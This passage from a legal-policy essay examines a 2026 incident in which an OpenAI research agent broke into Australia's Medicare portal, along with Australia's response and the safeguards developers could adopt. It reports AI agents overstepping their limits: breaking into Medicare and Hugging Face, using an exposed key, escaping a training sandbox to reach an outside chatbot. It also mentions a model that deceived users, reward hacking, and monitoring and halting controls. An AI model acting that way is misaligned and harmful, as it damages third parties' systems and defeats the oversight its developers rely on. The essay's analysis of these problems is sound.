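Australia needs an excuse only if disabling the servers would break a rule. On Britain's view of sovereignty, the operation might not break one, as long as it neither coerced the United States nor amounted to force. On the African Union's view, Australia would violate US sovereignty as soon as its operators gained access to the servers. Germany and Canada would look at the effects, and shutting down part of a commercial data centre could be serious enough to count as a violation.

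A state that shares Britain's view has the weakest complaint about the original intrusion but the most freedom to respond in kind. Under the African Union's rule, a state has a complaint from the moment of entry, but the same rule means it needs a legal excuse for almost any response inside a foreign network.

Australia has not published a threshold for when unauthorised entry into a network violates sovereignty. Its own operations against foreign hackers may help explain this, though the government has not given that reason. After the Medibank theft, The New Daily's *Australia to hack the hackers behind Medibank* (2022) reported that the federal police and the Australian Signals Directorate would run a permanent joint operation against such criminals. A minister promised to "hack the hackers". If Australia declared that every unauthorised entry violates sovereignty, it would have to justify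 each of these operations abroad.

The United States would also find it awkward to argue that nobody may disable a server in another country, because its August 2026 memorandum lets vetted companies do that to foreign criminals. But the United States could still distinguish a gang's server from a lawful company's data centre, and Australian officials who broke into the data centre could face charges under American law.

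A careful operation would suspend the agent's process or block its account instead of deleting data. That would meet the requirement that the response be reversible and spare other customers on the same machines, who might include American hospitals. But it might achieve little, because a large developer can run the same model in several places. If the agent carried on from a server in Norway, Australia would need a separate justification for acting there.

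A state may want to let a defensive agent choose the response for the sake of speed. Stroppa thinks states can cautiously use autonomous software for retorsion, but finds its use highly problematic for countermeasures, necessity and self-defence. She argued that the software available when she wrote could not determine whether an operation was unlawful, whether it was attributable to a state, or how strong a response would be proportionate. Agents have since become much more capable, but her objection largely holds because network traffic doesn't reveal who employed an agent's user or whether officials in Washington ignored a warning. An agent that only blocks connections on the state's own networks doesn't need this information.

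### Force in self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* gives examples that most states would accept, including cyber operations that kill or seriously injure people or cause significant damage to property. Corrupting payment records falls far short of an armed attack, as does everything that AI agents are known to have done in foreign government networks in 2026.

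Even if an agent killed people, force against a private company's servers would be controversial. Some states claim a right to use force against a private group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Turkey used this argument in 1996 to justify operations against militants in northern Iraq. Terranova wants to drop "unable" from this test because poor countries will often be unable to stop attacks that use AI, and would lose the protection of their sovereignty without choosing to. Her argument is persuasive for agents, especially because Australia could usually block an agent without using force.

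### What Australia did

The Medicare agent had finished long before the Australian government knew about it, so Australia had nothing left to disable. Australia could have protested to the United States. Instead, Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September and complained to OpenAI, telling Sam Altman of his "extreme concern".

The Australian government set up a task force to investigate. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. In September the government also commissioned a rapid review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, working with five other bodies. These included Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, and the Australian Signals Directorate, so the review was not independent of the agencies involved.

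On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and said it had begun work on them. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full report for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Marles as saying it shows Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Without the report, outsiders can't reconcile this with the fact that Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

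A parliamentary committee already studying AI questioned OpenAI. Altman declined to appear at the hearing on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon. As Pearlman reports, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere. Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

In September Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By 10 November, Bot Mutiny was citing a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. When journalists asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. It is not publicly known whether the government referred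 the case to the police.

### The planned laws

The review recommended that the government consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if an AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

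This would fill much of the gap that the intent requirement leaves in the existing hacking offences. Australia already has a similar offence for bribery. Since 2024, a company has been liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. For AI, much would depend on what counts as harmful. Reading a few program files might not count. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws.

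The government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to seek or impose significant penalties. It is considering requiring AI companies to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, quickly report incidents to the government, and allow independent evaluation of their models. Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the evaluations.

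Australian law already requires some companies to report intrusions within 72 hours. The new rule would require the company whose agent caused the intrusion to report it, which makes more sense when the victim hasn't noticed it. The review also suggested legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses, modelled on "limited use" rules that restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. Such protection would encourage early reports, but if it were too broad, a company could avoid penalties by confessing promptly.

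Enforcement will depend heavily on market access. The new safeguards will apply to AI companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But OpenAI never planned to release the Medicare model. To cover a similar case, the law would have to treat a company that sells ChatGPT in Australia as responsible there for experiments it runs in the United States. Australia could then put pressure on the company's local business even if it could not collect a fine through an American court.

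The US government may object. The Trump administration has already criticised Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its plans for online safety rules, which it called censorship. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the UN, thinks Australia could lead other countries towards better safeguards, but is unsure how the US would react. Information Age reported that, as of 1 December, the Australian government still intended to introduce its legislation in 2027.

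### No allegation against the United States

Australian ministers publicly called the intrusion unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but they do not appear to have alleged a violation of sovereignty, unlawful intervention or a failure of due diligence. After the Medibank theft, however, Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus called on Russia to do all it could to stop people within its borders from committing such crimes. That was close to a demand for due diligence, though he did not accuse Russia of a legal breach either.

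The simplest explanation is that Australia had no good case against the United States on either attribution or due diligence. OpenAI had also come forward and apologised, unlike the Medibank thieves. Alliance politics may have contributed, but Australia's readiness to regulate American technology companies suggests it was not simply afraid of a dispute.

Australia's silence is weak evidence of its view of the law. A government may say nothing because it sees no breach, because it cannot prove one, or because it wants to keep the same freedom for its own operations. Other states therefore cannot treat the Medicare case as a precedent showing that such intrusions are lawful. Australia could still use the case to ask the US government for a modest commitment, such as a promise to pass on any report that an American company's agent has entered an Australian network.

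## How should developers constrain agents that can cross borders?

Developers should keep untested agents off the live internet. They should build released agents to stop when a site refuses them access, and to ask a person before any step that could break into or damage a system. When countries' laws conflict, the safest policy is to follow the strictest plausible rule, but only for serious acts, because an agent that applied it to every public page would be nearly useless.

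The law of negligence gives developers a reason to take these precautions now. A defendant can be liable if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly how. Blycha and colleagues argue that after the incidents of 2026, a company can't defend itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. A court would look at which precautions were available and what they would have cost. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. The case could produce one of the first rulings on which safeguards are adequate.

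### Whose law should an agent follow?

One policy is to follow the law of the agent's home state. The developer's lawyers already know it, and one set of rules covers every task. But following home law doesn't protect anyone from prosecution in the target state. Home law may also be much more permissive than the target's, as with the American memorandum of August 2026 that lets vetted companies break into foreign criminals' computers. And an agent can have several home states, whose laws may differ.

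Another policy is to follow the law of the target state. This fits hacking offences, which generally protect computers on a state's own territory. However, the agent has to find out where the computer is, and a site on a cloud service may be served from several countries. The developer would also have to keep up with the law of more than 190 states. Some of that law is oppressive, and an agent that obeyed all of it would help enforce, for example, a ban on reading an exiled newspaper.

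Under the third policy, the agent considers every law that could reasonably apply and obeys the strictest. It doesn't have to work out which country's courts would prevail, because it does only what all of the laws allow. But one country's ban then restricts users everywhere. Developers also need to limit which laws count as reasonably applicable, or the agent will refuse whenever it can imagine a prosecution. And the policy doesn't work when one law requires what another forbids, as when a European user demands the deletion of data that an American court has ordered a company to keep.

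A sensible developer would base the policy on what the agent is doing. Getting past an access control or damaging data is a crime in most countries, so applying the strictest rule to these acts would barely restrict legitimate users. For scans and logins, the agent should have permission and also comply with the target's law. For public pages, following home law and the site's notices is usually enough, unless the developer knows of a specific restriction on copying. The strictest rule should cover only laws that protect computers and data, so that one state's censorship laws don't restrict agents everywhere.

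### A refusal on a government site

Suppose a Californian laboratory asks an agent to find out how much Britain's health service spends per patient on skin medicines in one county, a task much like the one in the Medicare case. A government site publishes national totals. It also has county tables at numbered web addresses, with a notice telling bots to keep away from them, and the table for this county requires a staff login.

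| Possible next step | Home law (United States) | Target law (Britain) | Strictest plausible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the national totals | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Open county pages despite the notice | Probably continue | Unclear | Stop |
| Try other table numbers to see what the server returns | Arguable | Stop | Stop |
| Get past the staff login | Stop | Stop | Stop |

It is unclear whether accessing the data despite the notice would be an offence in Britain. The Computer Misuse Act covers access that a person knows is unauthorised, even if the owner hasn't protected the data. A notice is some evidence of such knowledge, although a prosecution over public statistics would be surprising. An American lawyer could defend trying other table numbers by arguing that a page without a password is open to everyone, but the British conviction of Daniel Cuthbert, who altered a charity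 site's web address to test its security, is a good reason for an agent not to try them.

All three policies forbid the agent from getting past the login. They would also have forbidden the Medicare break-in, so a better choice of law would not have prevented it. OpenAI's agent needed to stop when it was blocked, whichever country's law applied.

After stopping, the agent can report the national figure, explain that the county figure is behind a login and draft a freedom of information request. Anyone may send one to a British public authority, which normally has 20 working days to reply. That is too slow for a training run, so the laboratory has to reward the agent for reporting the refusal accurately. If only the right number earns a reward, training teaches the agent to keep trying. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was improving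 its reward systems to discourage unsafe behaviour and training models to be more honest about their limitations.

### Limits on network reach

If an agent can't reach a foreign computer, it can't carry out any of the six acts there. Cutting the connection reduces the risk of hacking charges and negligence claims. For a government's agent, it also reduces the risk of violating sovereignty. If the agent connects to one anyway, the developer can at least show that it took precautions.

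OpenAI promised Australia that agents in the research environments involved would use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. In October it went further and said it would no longer let its frontier (most advanced) models reach the internet during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. The most detailed account of it is in Japanese, in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. It therefore uses three barriers, which limit what the model's programs may do, separate those programs from the underlying machine, and cut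 the whole group of machines off from the internet.

Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing these barriers and, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, have found new paths to the internet. This is a good reason to run such tests and not to assume that the barriers will always hold. On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published its apology to Australia, a research agent got past the controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

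These limits don't help with products that have to browse. Even before release, OpenAI's employees use new models with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring at that stage. Operators can still restrict a released agent to a list of approved sites for a particular job.

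An agent trained on stored web pages may never encounter a refusal from a live site, so the laboratory should build refusals into the copies.

### Permission before scanning

A scan that might otherwise be a crime is ordinary security work if the system's owner has given written permission. The document should name the systems, the permitted tests, the dates and a person to call if something breaks. The operator also needs proof that whoever signed it controls the systems. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, run a similar check by asking applicants to place a code on the site. Such a check would have made it harder for the spies in the campaign Anthropic reported to pretend they were doing defensive testing.

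The agent's tools should enforce the scope by refusing to contact any address not on the list, because instructions alone are too weak. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody instructed the company's agents to target Hugging Face, yet they broke into its systems. For the American programme against foreign criminals, Just Security recommends testing agents on simulated networks first, then allowing AI operations only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk of losing control.

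An owner can consent only for its own systems. A company that rents part of a cloud server can't give permission on behalf of the other customers. If a hospital agrees to a test and the agent finds a supplier's password, the hospital's consent doesn't cover logging in to the supplier's network.

### Treating a refusal as final

Once a site has refused an agent, it is hard to argue that the owner permitted further access. An agent that stops when refused has probably not committed the basic offence of unauthorised access in Australia or Germany, but in Britain a deliberate attempt to log in can be an offence.

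The refusal should apply to the whole task. An agent that switches to another account, an outside download service or a helper agent is still ignoring the refusal. Developers could record refusals in a list that every agent on the task has to check.

Sometimes a system does not refuse an agent's request, so the agent has no refusal to obey. The gym's software let Andrew's agent cancel a stranger's place. Gibson reports that OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query the reporting system of Victoria's health department. Finding an exposed key does not give an agent permission to use it, so agents also need a rule against using credentials that nobody gave them.

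Requiring agents to always accept a site's refusal lets Amazon keep every competing shopping assistant out of its store, even where the law might let the customer use one. A developer could make an exception for a user's own account after taking legal advice, but the agent should not make that exception on its own.

### Identifying the agent and its operator

An agent that identifies itself gives site owners less reason to accuse its developer of deception, an accusation that made up a large part of Amazon's complaint against Perplexity. It also helps a target state determine whom to contact. No one has yet publicly confirmed whose agents tried to enter the website of Canada's archives.

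The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard in 2024 for signing web requests, as OpenAI's cloud browser does. Other standards help agents work with programs and accounts:

- Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data.
- Agent2Agent lets agents from different organisations exchange messages.
- OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

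Blycha and colleagues argue that protocols like these can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that links each agent to an identified person or company, along with a way to revoke an agent's authority.

A registry would work well for large developers, but criminals would not register, and people who run published models at home might not either. Identifying an agent also doesn't give it permission to use a site. It makes the agent easier to block, which gives developers a reason to disguise their agents unless sites treat identified ones better. A site normally needs the operator's name and an emergency contact, but not the user's name.

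### Human approval

A person who has to approve a high-risk step can catch a mistake before it becomes an intrusion. Approval also affects criminal liability. In the Medicare case, apparently nobody intended unauthorised access, but a manager who knowingly approved bypassing a login would have that intent and could face charges. That risk may make developers wary of approval systems, but it also gives the manager a strong reason to refuse.

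A person cannot approve every step an agent takes. Reviewing the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face incident at ten seconds each would have taken 47 hours. Developers should therefore require human approval only for a short list of acts, such as scanning an outside system, using new credentials or changing someone else's data. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run an automatic reviewer that sends potentially dangerous steps back to the employee.

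The approver needs to know who owns the target system, whether the owner has refused access and what the agent would change. Even then, an engineer in California may not know British hacking law. Andrew also could not have consented to cancelling someone else's place at the gym, however clearly his agent had asked him.

### Logs fit for use as evidence

Good logs help investigators establish what an agent did and what the people behind it knew. They should contain the task, every command and reply, the network settings, and any alerts and approvals. Times should be in a single time zone, since accounts of the Medicare intrusion gave different dates depending on the country. To make tampering evident, developers can include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one and keep copies of the log on a system that neither the agent nor its operators can alter.

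The software surrounding the agent should write the log, because the agent's own account may be wrong. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users. A complete log would also have helped OpenAI check its first account to Australia, which its later account contradicted on credentials.

Logs can hurt the developer as well as help it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can continue. Such a document could show that a company took reasonable care, but also that managers knowingly accepted a risk, which matters for recklessness and for Germany's concept of conditional intent. A developer that kept no records to avoid this would look careless and have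 little evidence in its favour.

Logging does not prevent intrusions. Logs of customers' agents may also contain private information, so developers need to limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

### A way to halt runs

A developer that discovers an intrusion has to be able to stop it. If its staff knowingly let the agent continue, they may then have the intent that was missing at the start. The home state may also be unable to meet its duty of due diligence unless the developer acts quickly.

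OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models' output also stops if the system fails. Because the system works on the computers that run the models, it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a stop function.

The decision can take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected the agent's contact with the chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours after the review began. In August, the company had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Either staff missed that deadline or the alert did not have the highest priority.

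Developers should let the system pause a run automatically when it detects a serious breach, and let people decide whether to restart it. A quick pause matters because, at the average pace of the Hugging Face incident, agents would take three or four more actions in 35 seconds but nearly 900 in two and a half hours. OpenAI now uses this approach if its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

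OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Halting an agent can't recover copied files or repair altered data, and a developer can't halt a published model running on somebody else's computer.

### Prompt notice

Prompt notice can reduce the damage, and so the developer's liability, because the victim can fix the flaw and preserve its own logs.

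A developer should contact both the victim's security team and the national cyber authority, by telephone if urgent. At the parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon said OpenAI had only emailed Services Australia because staff saw the matter as a technical one and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon accepted that they should have told government officials directly, and said the company now reports incidents immediately.

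The first message can be short, with details to follow. It should give the time, the affected systems, what the agent is known to have done, whether it took credentials, and a contact who will answer. The developer should also report failed attempts to get past an access control, because the victim may find signs of them and suspect a foreign state.

Under OpenAI's November policy, the company investigates every failure of its safeguards, including harmless ones, and discloses them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that caused the incident, but the company still judges what is appropriate. Mandatory reporting laws could remove some of that discretion. Neither a law nor a policy helps if the victim doesn't read its messages, and an early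 public announcement could reveal a flaw before the victim has fixed it.

### Agents designed to obey the law

Developers can't write a rule for every situation. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing agents to obey the law. The core of the proposal, as summarised in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), is that an agent should refuse an illegal act even when the act would benefit the person it works for.

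O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents. They focus on high-stakes settings such as government and on central parts of the law such as criminal and constitutional law. Their argument starts from agency law, which assumes that human agents have their own obligation to obey the law. An employee who breaks into a competitor's office, for example, can't escape punishment by saying that the boss ordered it. This obligation limits what an employer can get done through human agents. Software has no such obligation, so an employer could use an AI agent for work that most employees would refuse.

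A law-following agent would refuse a task with a criminal scope, whereas a scope list can't stop a user who writes one. The agent could also recognise an unlawful step that nobody had thought to put on the approval list.

The main objection is that an agent often can't determine which law applies. It may lack information about where a server is, who owns it or whether the owner has agreed to the access. Even with all the facts, it would face conflicting legal positions, since the African Union and Britain disagree about whether a state's agent may enter a foreign network. Kolt and colleagues add that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to software. They also warn that acts that are harmless when a person does them may cause harm at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, one request to a library catalogue is lawful, but a thousand agents each making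 one could crash it.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which an agent's legal instructions would include the laws that apply to each act when it occurs. This could work for clear rules, such as a reporting deadline, if someone keeps the instructions up to date. It can't settle questions on which governments or courts disagree.

The objection is much weaker for computer break-ins than for copyright or data protection. Break-ins are widely illegal, so an agent can stop at an access control without deciding whose law forbids it, and ask a person when it is unsure. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is therefore most useful for serious acts that most countries prohibit, and less useful for deciding whether an agent may copy a foreign database.

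A more practical problem is that agents may not reliably follow such rules. OpenAI warned in August that "reward hacking" becomes a more serious risk as models gain the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model reward hacks when it earns high rewards in training without achieving what its developers intended. An agent trained to obey the law might likewise learn only to pass the tests used in its training.

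Laboratories also run agents so often that even a tiny failure rate matters. If one run in a million ended in an intrusion, a billion runs would produce a thousand intrusions. Aviv Nahum, the head of a security company, told Smalley and Greig that developers should not make an agent responsible for its own containment. Training an agent to obey the law can make intrusions rarer, but the network limits and the controls for halting a run have to work even when the agent breaks the law.
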